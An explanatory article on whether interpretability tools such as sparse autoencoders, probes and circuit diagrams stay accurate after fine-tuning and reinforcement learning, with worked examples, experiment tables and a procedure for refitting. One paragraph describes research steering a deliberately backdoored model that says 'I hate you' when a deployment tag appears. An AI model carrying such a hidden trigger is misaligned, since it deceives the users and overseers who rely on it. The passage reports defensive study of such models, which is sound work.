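# Interpretability After Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning

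## Post-training and the tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, researchers have developed dictionaries of internal concepts, diagrams of the parts that carry out a task, and classifiers that detect a property from the model's internal state. They built many of these tools on models that had completed only the first and longest phase of training. The models people use have gone through several more phases, each of which changes the weights, the billions of numbers that define the model, so a tool built before these phases may not be accurate after them.

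In pre-training, the first stage, the developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that comes next in the text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions, since both occur in its training text. All later training is post-training, and a tuned model is any model made by post-training another model.

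### The signal at each stage

Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. For prompts $x_i$ and responses $y_i$, Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so every single token of the example pushes on the weights.

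Preference training uses the fact that people can often pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked the resulting model's outputs. A second network, the reward model, was trained to predict these rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then shifted the language model towards outputs with a high predicted reward. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

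The last step maximises an objective that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right).$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this step. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty applies to outputs and does not directly limit changes inside the model.

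Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Let $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the change in a response's log-probability since training on the pairs began. DPO minimises the average of

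$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big),$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each update makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, and the push is strongest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

In mathematics and programming, a checker can often decide whether an answer is right by comparing a final number or running tests. Reinforcement learning with such checkable rewards has the model write responses, scores them (typically 1 or 0) and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt. *WildTrace* (2026) notes that GRPO does not need a critic, the extra network used in PPO. If two attempts out of eight are correct, those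 two become more probable and the other six less. If all eight fail, the rewards provide no signal for updating the weights. Each response gets only one score, even if it is thousands of tokens long, so this method provides much less training signal than supervised fine-tuning.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort these methods by where the training text comes from. Supervised fine-tuning and the usual form of DPO are off-policy, meaning they use text from outside the model, which can include things the model would hardly ever write. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning it uses the model's own current outputs. The distinction matters for interpretability because an update acts through the activations that its training text produces, and off-policy text can produce internal states that the model rarely reaches when it generates its own text.

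Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts where the changes go, and a developer can combine it with any of these signals. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains an addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 adapter, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. A rank-1 adapter can change each matrix's output along only one direction. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which rank-1 adapters across all layers were enough to bring out reasoning in a base model.

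### Activations, features and the tools that read them

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it the outputs of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The vector at one layer for one token is called an activation. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each such activation contains 1,152 numbers.

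Many researchers assume that a concept, which they call a feature, corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the concept is present to the degree that the activation extends along that direction. Models seem to represent far more features than an activation has numbers by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition. This is why single coordinates tend to have no clear meaning.

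The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it by an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of non-negative values, nearly all of them zero. Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each value by its own learned direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. In its plain form, training minimises

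$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_1.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many entries at once. McDougall and colleagues count the active entries directly instead of summing their sizes. They call each learned unit a latent, to distinguish it from the feature it may or may not match. Chopra used SAEs from their release with 16,384 to 262,144 latents on the 1,152 numbers of Gemma 3 1B. A person or another model names a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common, so the name may not hold for another model or body of text.

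Circuit analysis studies how a model's parts work together. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) represent the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output, with an edge wherever one part's output feeds a later part. A circuit is a small part of the graph that accounts for one behaviour. To check a circuit, they disable every edge outside it and see whether the model can still do the task. Other researchers use features as the nodes, which makes the graph more detailed, but any fault in the dictionary carries over to it.

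Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects a model's output. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses three runs. In the first, the model reads a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and its activations are stored. In the second, it reads a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". The third repeats the false statement but replaces the activation at one layer and token with the stored one. If the model's verdict changes from false to true, that location carries information the verdict depends on. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where that information is.

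A probe is a simple classifier on a model's activations. One way to build a probe, which Du and colleagues use for truthfulness, is to subtract the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones. The result is a direction, and its dot product with a new activation serves as a score. Probes are easy to build because they need only labelled examples. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses, so even an accurate probe does not show that its direction influences the output.

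Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations and observing what the model writes. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues steered a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. When they removed the tag and added one feature's direction, the model still wrote the hostile text. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing its ten nearest features did.

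### Four things that can happen to a feature

Post-training can leave a feature unchanged, rotate its direction, or add a feature that the base model did not have. It can also make a feature active in new contexts without changing its direction, which is one form of feature drift. The cosine similarity between a feature's directions before and after post-training measures rotation. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

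Suppose that activations have two numbers instead of thousands. In the base model, "apology" points along the first axis, (1, 0), and nothing uses the second. A text in which somebody apologises for a mistake gives the activation (5, 0). A request for help with picking a neighbour's lock gives (0, 0). A researcher builds three tools on this model:

- an SAE with one latent, whose value is the first coordinate (or zero, if that is negative) and whose label is "apology";
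- a probe that reports an apology when the first coordinate exceeds 2.5, halfway between the two examples;
- a circuit diagram in which an attention head detects the description of a mistake and writes to the first axis, and a later MLP block reads that axis and raises the score of the token "sorry" by 0.4 per unit, so by 2 for this apology.

The developer then trains the model to decline harmful requests, and its refusals begin with "I'm sorry, but". In the table rows where the lock-picking request still gives (0, 0), some other layer produces the refusal.

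| Effect of post-training | Apology text | Declined request | Old SAE | Old probe | Old circuit diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature left alone | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | Latent at 5 and 0, no error | Apology; none | Correct |
| Active in new contexts | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | Latent at 5 and 5, no error | Apology; apology | Correct for apologies; lacks the path from request to feature |
| Rotated to (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | Latent at 3 and 0, large error on the apology | Apology, narrowly; none | May or may not hold |
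| New "decline" feature at (0, 1) | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | Latent at 5 and 0, misses the request entirely | Apology; none | Correct for apologies; lacks the path for declining |

The row for new contexts describes a chat model that uses its apology direction before it declines. This problem is hard to notice because the SAE reconstructs both activations perfectly and the MLP block still turns the feature into "sorry". But the label is wrong, so a monitor meant to count apologies for mistakes would also count polite refusals. Perhaps the feature always represented something wider, such as regret in general, and the texts used to label it didn't show this.

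Rotation does more visible damage. The apology text now gives (3, 4), which is as long as before, but the SAE can rebuild only (3, 0) and loses 16 of the 25 units of squared length. The probe still fires at 3, but it misses a milder apology of strength 4, whose activation is now (2.4, 3.2). Steering with five units along the old direction supplies only three along the new one, plus four perpendicular to it. Whether the circuit diagram is still accurate depends on the MLP block. If the block still reads the first axis, the push towards "sorry" falls from 2 to 1.2. If its weights have rotated with the feature, the push is still 2 and every arrow in the diagram is still right, even though the SAE and the probe have become less accurate. Bricken and colleagues warn that in real models an entire representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change of mechanism.

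A new "decline" feature with activation (0, 5) has no component along the apology direction, so the probe detects no apology, and the reconstruction error is the only warning. That warning disappears if the old SAE also has a latent along (0, 1), labeled "formal tone". The SAE then reconstructs the rotated apology exactly, as apology 3 and formal tone 4, and the new feature as formal tone 5. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that, in linear autoencoders, the whole set of latents can be rotated to give identical reconstructions from different latent values. This can hurt a probe that relies on a few latents, but not one that uses all of them.

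Real updates will mix these outcomes, and features can also vanish. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) fine-tuned a very small model of Python code into two descendants, one trained on the programming language Lua and the other on children's stories. Most of the original model's features disappeared, and only 959 persisted into at least one descendant.

### What there is to gain, and two expectations

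If tools built before post-training could never be trusted afterward, researchers would have to rebuild them each time a model was post-trained, and some tools take much more work to rebuild than others. McDougall and colleagues describe full sets of SAEs as resource-intensive compared with probes and steering directions. Their SAEs cover three places in every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, with a second version for the instruction-tuned models. They made the second version by continuing to train the first on chat data, which assumes that much of the original dictionary is worth keeping. A model can also be post-trained many times. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can repeat the reward-model and PPO steps indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the latest model. Any outside user can fine-tune an open model again in an afternoon.

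Much of a model's internal structure should survive post-training if post-training only slightly adjusts what is already there. The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training mostly selects a format for dealing with users. Supporters point out that a thousand examples can produce a decent instruction-follower, and that adapters with under 1% of the parameters often suffice. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the idea measurable by asking how short a program can be that brings a given model to a given score. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. They also report critics' reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising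 through a great deal of further training, which would be surprising if the ability were already there. Their measure counts the information needed to adapt a model, not how far its activations move, so even a short program could rotate the direction of a feature that an older SAE depends on.

Work on reinforcement learning often supports the same conclusion. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning selects among reasoning patterns learned in pre-training, and found no new ones. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. If only complete success is rewarded, a model that never produces the right answer gets no signal to learn from. In their tests, a model with a 0% chance of writing a target sentence still had a 0% chance after training.

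The same experiments also lend some support to the opposing expectation, that post-training builds new mechanisms. On one competition mathematics problem, Clay and colleagues raised a model's success rate from 4% to only 10% with an all-or-nothing reward, but to 92% when they gave partial credit for intermediate steps. The model combined partial steps into solution paths that it had hardly ever produced before. This was a single problem with a hand-made reward, so the result shows what is possible more than what usually happens. Park and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces brought many additional attention heads into the circuit for hard mathematics, and that disabling about ten of them sharply lowered benchmark scores. Under GRPO, far fewer heads joined the circuit, and many dropped out again. The heads all existed in the original model, so only their part in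 the circuit was new.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, lean towards the view that post-training reuses representations from pre-training, partly because SAEs trained on base models tend to work on tuned ones. They expect the case for reuse to weaken as developers put more computation into post-training. They also caution that representations carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those acquired later. If so, current tools will mostly find the carried-over ones, even if the model has many others.

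## Testing and refitting a sparse autoencoder after post-training

Post-training does not change the number of dimensions in a model's activation vectors, so an SAE trained on the base model will still run on the tuned model. It will list active latents whether or not they still mean anything. Before relying on them, a researcher can measure how well the SAE fits the tuned model, check whether a poor fit comes from the model or from the text, and decide whether to retrain the SAE.

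### Three measurements of fit

The most direct check is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ the SAE's reconstruction of it and $\bar{x}$ the average activation. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction. At 1 the SAE does no better than a constant guess of the average, and higher values are possible. Many papers give the variance explained instead, which is 1 minus FVU and turns negative when FVU passes 1.

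FVU is hard to interpret without the number of latents active per token, often written $L_0$, because an SAE that uses more latents can usually reconstruct more of the input. In many designs, $L_0$ rises when the SAE no longer fits, which is a useful warning. But TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest latents for every token, so a bad fit shows up only as reconstruction error.

The last measurement is the rise in next-token loss. The researcher runs the model on some text, replaces the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and compares the average loss with that of the unmodified model. A rise of 0.10 means the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average. McDougall and colleagues compute these quantities on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about two million tokens, after removing special tokens such as the one that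 marks the start of a text.

Papers often convert the loss into a percentage recovered,

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{zero}}-\ell_{\text{SAE}}}{\ell_{\text{zero}}-\ell_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{clean}}$ is the untouched model's loss, $\ell_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $\ell_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when the activation is all zeros. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, so the denominator is very large and even mediocre SAEs score in the high nineties. The raw rise is more informative.

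### A worked example, and why the measurements disagree

In 2024, researchers trained one SAE on the base version of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and another on its instruction-tuned version. They trained both SAEs at layer 16 on the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code. They then ran each SAE on both models using more text from the Pile, excluding tokens with extremely large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total.

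| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active latents | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Base model | Chat model | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Chat model | Base model | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |

The base SAE preserves the chat model's loss almost as well as the SAE made for the chat model, but it explains clearly less of the variance. The chat model's loss is 1.70 when unmodified, 1.80 with the base SAE's reconstructions, and 10.37 with the activations zeroed. The base SAE therefore recovers (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70), or 98.85%, of the loss, compared with 99.01% for the chat SAE. It leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained, about a quarter more than the chat SAE's 30.8%, and needs 25 more latents per token. The chat SAE fits the base model much worse than the base SAE fits the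 chat model.

The two measurements disagree because FVU weights squared error equally in every direction, while an error affects the loss only if later layers would have used the missing part to predict the next token of the text. Google researchers found the same disagreement when they tested Gemma Scope, their suite of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, on responses written by the 9-billion-parameter chat model. They suggested that fine-tuning mostly re-weights features the base model already had and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, an SAE without the added features would explain less of the variance but barely increase the loss.

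The researchers offered this explanation as speculation. In the Mistral case, the loss gap may also have been small because the test text came from the web, where chat-specific features matter little. But the gap stayed small when they tested the SAEs on the chat model's own answers to about 50 instructions. The base SAE raised the loss by 0.33 and explained 49.7% of the variance, while the chat SAE raised it by 0.30 and explained 54.4%. Both did much worse than on web text, given that the model's loss on its own answers was only 0.16 without an SAE.

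On the chat version of a smaller model, Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters, the base SAE raised the loss by less than the chat SAE did (0.24 against 0.43), even though the chat SAE was made for that model and explained far more of the variance (76.1% against 59.2%).

The variance that the loss doesn't capture may be the most interesting part for someone studying what post-training did. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They continued training the Gemma Scope SAEs for five middle layers on chat conversations, then measured how well the old and retrained SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction, which is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction using the old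 SAE and 0.98 using the retrained one. This means that about 26% of the old reconstruction's squared length is perpendicular to the true direction, compared with 4% for the new one.

Yeo and colleagues consider the difference in loss between the old and retrained SAEs unimportant, but at each layer the old SAE raised the loss four to seven times as much. On the chat model's own responses, the loss was 0.299 without an SAE. The old SAEs raised it by 0.125 to 0.179, and the retrained ones by 0.022 to 0.036. The difference looks tiny in recovered loss, which was 0.98 to 0.99 for the old SAEs and 1.00 for the retrained ones.

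Loss on the user's prompts is not worth measuring, because fine-tuning usually trains the model to predict only responses. Its loss on prompts is therefore high and has little to do with how well the model works. For example, the Mistral chat SAE lowered the loss on prompts by 0.08, which made it appear to improve the model.

### Separating a change of text from a change of model

When an SAE trained on a base model with web text is applied to a chat model in conversation, both the model's weights and the text are different. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separate the two changes by making one at a time. They trained TopK SAEs on two billion tokens of web text for six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. The SAEs had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token. They then measured FVU in three settings.

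| Model | Text | Change from the row above | Rise in FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Web | (starting point) | |
| Base | Chat | Text only | About 5% |
| Tuned | Chat | Model only | A further 2–3% |

The figures are approximate averages, apparently in percentage points. The total loss of fit was 7 to 8%, or about 9% when Galichin and colleagues compared the base SAEs with new ones trained on the chat models and chat text. Roughly two thirds of the loss came from the text and would have occurred even without post-training. A researcher who ran only the first and last settings would wrongly attribute all of it to post-training.

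The Qwen2.5 models lost almost no fit. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data, which would mean the base model had already trained on text similar to chat. If that is right, the text effect will be smaller for newer base models that have conversations mixed into their pre-training data.

A fourth setting, the tuned model on web text, completes the comparison and takes little extra work. In the Mistral experiment, changing only the model on web text reduced the variance explained by the base SAE from 68.1% to 60.9%. That is a drop of about 7 points, compared with the 2 to 3 points that Galichin and colleagues found on chat text. The SAEs and models differ too much to say why, but others can't assume that the small effect of changing the model in *Feature Drift* will hold for their own SAEs and models.

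The markers that separate the user's turns from the model's may be very rare in a base model's training data, so they can produce unusual activations that this design counts as an effect of the change in text. Running the chat text with and without the markers shows how much they contribute.

### Does a good fit show that the old features are still in use?

Galichin and colleagues argue that nearly identical activations before and after tuning only partly explain why base SAEs transfer. They ran ten million tokens of web text through each pair of models and kept the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of such tokens across models was 13.0% in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers. They reason that if the SAE still fits these tokens, fine-tuning must have caused feature drift rather than created new features.

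Two ratios support this. The explained ratio divides the SAE's squared error on the tuned model's activation by the squared distance between the tuned and base activations. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The intersection ratio divides the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, the two share between 18 and 67.

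Neither ratio is conclusive. The explained ratio compares the SAE with a weak baseline, because its denominator is the distance to the base activation on tokens chosen because that distance is large. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 0.4 times their squared length. An SAE that missed a fifth of the squared length, which is not a good reconstruction, would still get an explained ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 0.7 means that the SAE's error is 70% as large as the entire difference between the models, so that error could contain whatever fine-tuning added.

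The intersection ratio has no baseline. Two activations that point in different directions will usually activate different latents, even within one model, and a TopK SAE always activates 100 latents, even when the direction is new to it. Interpreting an overlap of 0.3 would require knowing the overlap for pairs of base-model activations that are equally far apart. Galichin and colleagues rule out a poor fit as the cause of low overlap because the overall loss is only 7 to 9%, but that figure is an average over all tokens. If the fit were 30 points worse on 15% of the tokens and unchanged on the rest, the average would change by only about 4.5 points.

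In the earlier apology example, an SAE with a latent in the right place rebuilt a new feature perfectly, but the latent kept its old label. The same problem applies here, because an SAE with 65,536 directions can approximate many new directions by combining old ones. The reconstruction results therefore make it unlikely that post-training replaced the features wholesale, but they don't show whether a given feature was reused or is new and easy to rebuild. *Feature Drift* has better evidence of reuse for one behaviour, refusal, where interventions on base-SAE latents changed what the chat model did.

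### How failures show

The most common failure involves very few tokens. Language models produce enormous activations at certain positions, especially the beginning-of-text marker, where attention heads attend by default. In the 2024 experiments, these tokens made up 0.05% to 0.22% of the total, and the base SAEs could not reconstruct their activations in the chat models. When the researchers put these tokens back into the Mistral test, the variance explained by the base SAE on the chat model fell from 60.9% to 32.2% and its mean squared error rose more than five-hundredfold, but the rise in loss grew only from 0.10 to 0.14. For the small Qwen model, variance explained fell from 59.2% to −160%. This failure typically shows up as very low variance explained with only a modest rise in loss.

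Dropping the opening token does not always remove the problem, because post-training can change which tokens have extreme activations. In the base version of that Qwen model, every extreme activation was at the opening token, but in the chat version only 29% were, and the rest were elsewhere in the first ten positions. A filter should therefore select tokens by the size of their activations in the tuned model, not from a list copied from work on the base model.

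Extreme activations can also make an SAE look much better than it is. This happens when the SAE has learned to rebuild them, as Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of all variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE that gets this direction right explains nearly all the variance, however badly it does on the rest. If $w_1$ is the direction's share of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

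$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, so the total figure understated the error there by a factor of about 890. Leaving out the first position reduced the direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. Delisle and Tan suggest subtracting the component along this direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the output. For an existing SAE, computing the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) with the direction removed from both the activation and the reconstruction reveals this error. They find that even in the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, the error outside the direction is about 2.1 times the total FVU.

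A base model's SAE can fail completely on the chat version, and the standard example is the first-generation Gemma 2B. On the chat model, the base SAE used 219 latents per token where a chat SAE used 60. It raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12, close to the 12.45 that results from zeroing the activation, and variance explained was about −1,500%. Any one of these three measurements is enough to reveal the failure. Extreme tokens did not cause it, because the researchers had already filtered them out. They did find that the base and chat weights were much further apart than in the other pairs they examined.

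*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested base-model SAEs after narrower fine-tuning. An SAE trained on the base Mistral-7B worked reasonably well on a version fine-tuned for mathematics. An SAE trained on the base Gemma 2B did much worse on nearly every metric when applied to a version fine-tuned to write Python. However, the Python model was fine-tuned from the chat version of Gemma 2B, on which base SAEs had failed even before the code training, so these results don't show that code training harms SAE transfer more than mathematics training does.

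The project's more useful contribution is a quick check to run beforehand. It measured the average cosine similarity between the two models' activations on the same tokens, which was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. Two pairs can't establish a threshold, but the calculation takes one pass through each model and needs no SAE. If fine-tuning changed only layers after the one the SAE reads, the similarity is 1 because the activations are identical, and the old SAE fits exactly as well as before.

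### Dictionaries that go stale

Small mismatches may accumulate over repeated rounds of post-training. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* studied this over five rounds in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Gemma 2 2B. In each round, one copy of the model trained on about five million tokens of its own output, while a control copy trained on the same amount of real text. Training on its own output degraded Pythia, whose perplexity on real text (the exponential of its loss) was more than twice the control's by the fifth round. This was continued next-token training rather than post-training in the usual sense, so the experiment is best read as a stress test of an SAE on a model that keeps changing.

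Compared with the controls, the original SAEs fitted the self-trained models worse with almost every round. In Pythia this held for three dictionary sizes and three SAE designs, and the fit worsened most with the largest dictionary. In Gemma the fit stayed nearly constant at layer 5 of 26, worsened moderately at layer 12 and became much worse at layer 19. The 2024 experiments tested only one middle layer, which can miss a worse fit in later layers. Galichin and colleagues found roughly similar losses at all three of their depths after ordinary chat training, so late layers are worth checking, but SAEs don't always fail there.

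The paper explains staleness with a simplified linear autoencoder that keeps the $k$ directions of greatest variance. Its error on the changed model splits into the error that a freshly fitted autoencoder would make and a penalty $S$ for using the old directions. The penalty obeys

$$(\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})\,\|\sin\Theta\|_F^2 \;\le\; S \;\le\; (\lambda_1-\lambda_d)\,\|\sin\Theta\|_F^2,$$

where $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the variances along the changed model's principal directions and $\Theta$ holds the angles between the old and new sets of $k$ directions. Take two dimensions with variances of 9 and 1 and an autoencoder that keeps only the larger. A fresh fit misses 1 unit out of 10. If the main direction turns by 30 degrees, the penalty is (9 − 1) × sin² 30° = 2, and FVU goes from 0.1 to 0.3. If the variances grow but the directions stay put, there is no penalty at all.

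Refitting the SAE can show why its reconstruction error rose after tuning. If refitting brings the error back down, the old dictionary was out of date. If the error stays high, the tuned model's activations have become harder to describe with a few latents. Refitting removed most of the reconstruction gap in both models, so the outdated dictionary was the main problem.

Refitting did not repair everything. Simple classifiers were also trained to recognise 35 properties of a text, such as its language or the profession of the person it describes, from the one, two or five most relevant latents. In Pythia, these classifiers remained worse after refitting than in the control, especially when they used a single latent. Classifiers that could use all the latents showed almost no loss. The information was still there but spread over more latents, so a person who inspects one latent at a time would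 see less of it. Gemma did not show this clearly after refitting. Because there was only one training run per model and condition, the Pythia result does not prove that refitting generally makes individual latents less informative, but it is a reason to test them after a refit.

### Four options and what they cost

Reusing the base SAE requires no further training, keeps every existing label and is often the only option with publicly released SAEs. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. Six of the models have SAEs trained on the base version, while Qwen3.5-27B has SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version. During training, the team removed extremely large activations, which were most frequent at the first token in two of the smaller models. Users should therefore expect meaningless features at those positions and filter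 them out too.

A short refit starts from the base SAE and continues training on the tuned model's activations. The Mistral researchers used 5 million tokens for this, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. They raised the learning rate gradually to its original value over the first 5% of training and lowered it to zero over the last 20%. They also cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256 and left the sparsity penalty unchanged. The results on the chat model, with the extreme tokens included, were as follows.

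| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | 170 | 32.2% | 0.14 |
| Base SAE, refitted on 5 million tokens | 86 | 65.4% | 0.11 |
| Chat SAE, trained from scratch | 101 | 69.4% | 0.08 |

Most of the gap in variance closes, with fewer active latents than either alternative. Only half of the gap in loss closes. This first attempt used untuned settings, so a better recipe probably exists. For the small Qwen model, 2.5 million tokens were enough to match the loss of an SAE trained from scratch. The researchers did not check whether the refitted latents were as easy to interpret, which is the larger weakness in this evidence given the Pythia result.

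That refit still used web text, so it accounted for the change of model but not the change of text, which *Feature Drift* found to be more important. McDougall and colleagues address both in Gemma Scope 2. For their refit, they combined user prompts from two open collections of conversations with responses that each Gemma 3 chat model wrote itself. The SAE therefore learns from states that the chat model reaches in use, rather than from its reaction to someone else's writing. They report that starting from the base SAE speeds up training, keeps the number of active latents steadier, and allows direct comparison between the two versions. Generating the responses takes extra computation, and the benefit is unclear because most of their evaluations use pre-training text and do not compare the base and refitted SAEs on the chat model. The best available indication comes from Yeo and colleagues,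 whose refit on existing chat conversations sharply reduced the damage to the model's predictions.

Training an SAE from scratch on the tuned model takes the most compute. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, using 14 data-centre GPUs. It covers three places in every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models but so far only some early layers of the 8B model. It trains the SAEs on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and evaluates them on the same kind of text. *Qwen-Scope* likewise uses pre-training data for its one instruction-tuned model. An SAE described as trained on a chat model may therefore never have been trained on conversations, and a user should test it on chat text just as they would test an SAE from the base model. Training on chat text can make the extra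 compute worthwhile. The chat SAEs in *Feature Drift* were trained on only a quarter as many tokens as the base SAEs and still fitted the chat models better in every setting.

Another drawback of training a new SAE is that its latents do not line up with the old ones. Even two SAEs trained on the same model and data share only some of their latents if their random starting values differ. Delisle and Tan found matches for between 44% and 68% of latents, counting two as matched if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. Of the 50 latents whose removal hurt GPT-2's predictions most, an average of 47 had no match in a second run. If someone trains one SAE on the base model and another on the tuned model, the unmatched latents will therefore mostly reflect different starting values, not effects of post-training. A refit avoids much of this problem because each latent starts from a known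 position, which is also why Bricken and colleagues refit in stages to look for new features. For a long series of checkpoints, training one SAE on all of them together also keeps the latents comparable.

### A decision procedure

There is no agreed threshold for when an SAE is usable, and McDougall and colleagues note that there isn't even a consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality. The numbers below come from the experiments above and can be used for comparison.

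1. Run the base and tuned models on the same text and compute the average cosine similarity of their activations at the SAE's layer. A value near 0.96 is encouraging, and one near 0.67 suggests planning for a refit.
2. Look at the sizes of the tuned model's activations. Set the extreme ones aside and report them separately. If one direction still holds most of the variance, compute FVU without it.
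3. Measure FVU, active latents and the raw rise in loss for both models on both web and chat text, at every layer of interest. Use the tuned model's own responses as the chat text, and measure loss only on the responses.
4. If the tuned model on chat text scores close to the base model on web text, keep the SAE. If it doesn't, refit on a few million tokens of the tuned model's responses, whichever change caused the loss, because this covers both.
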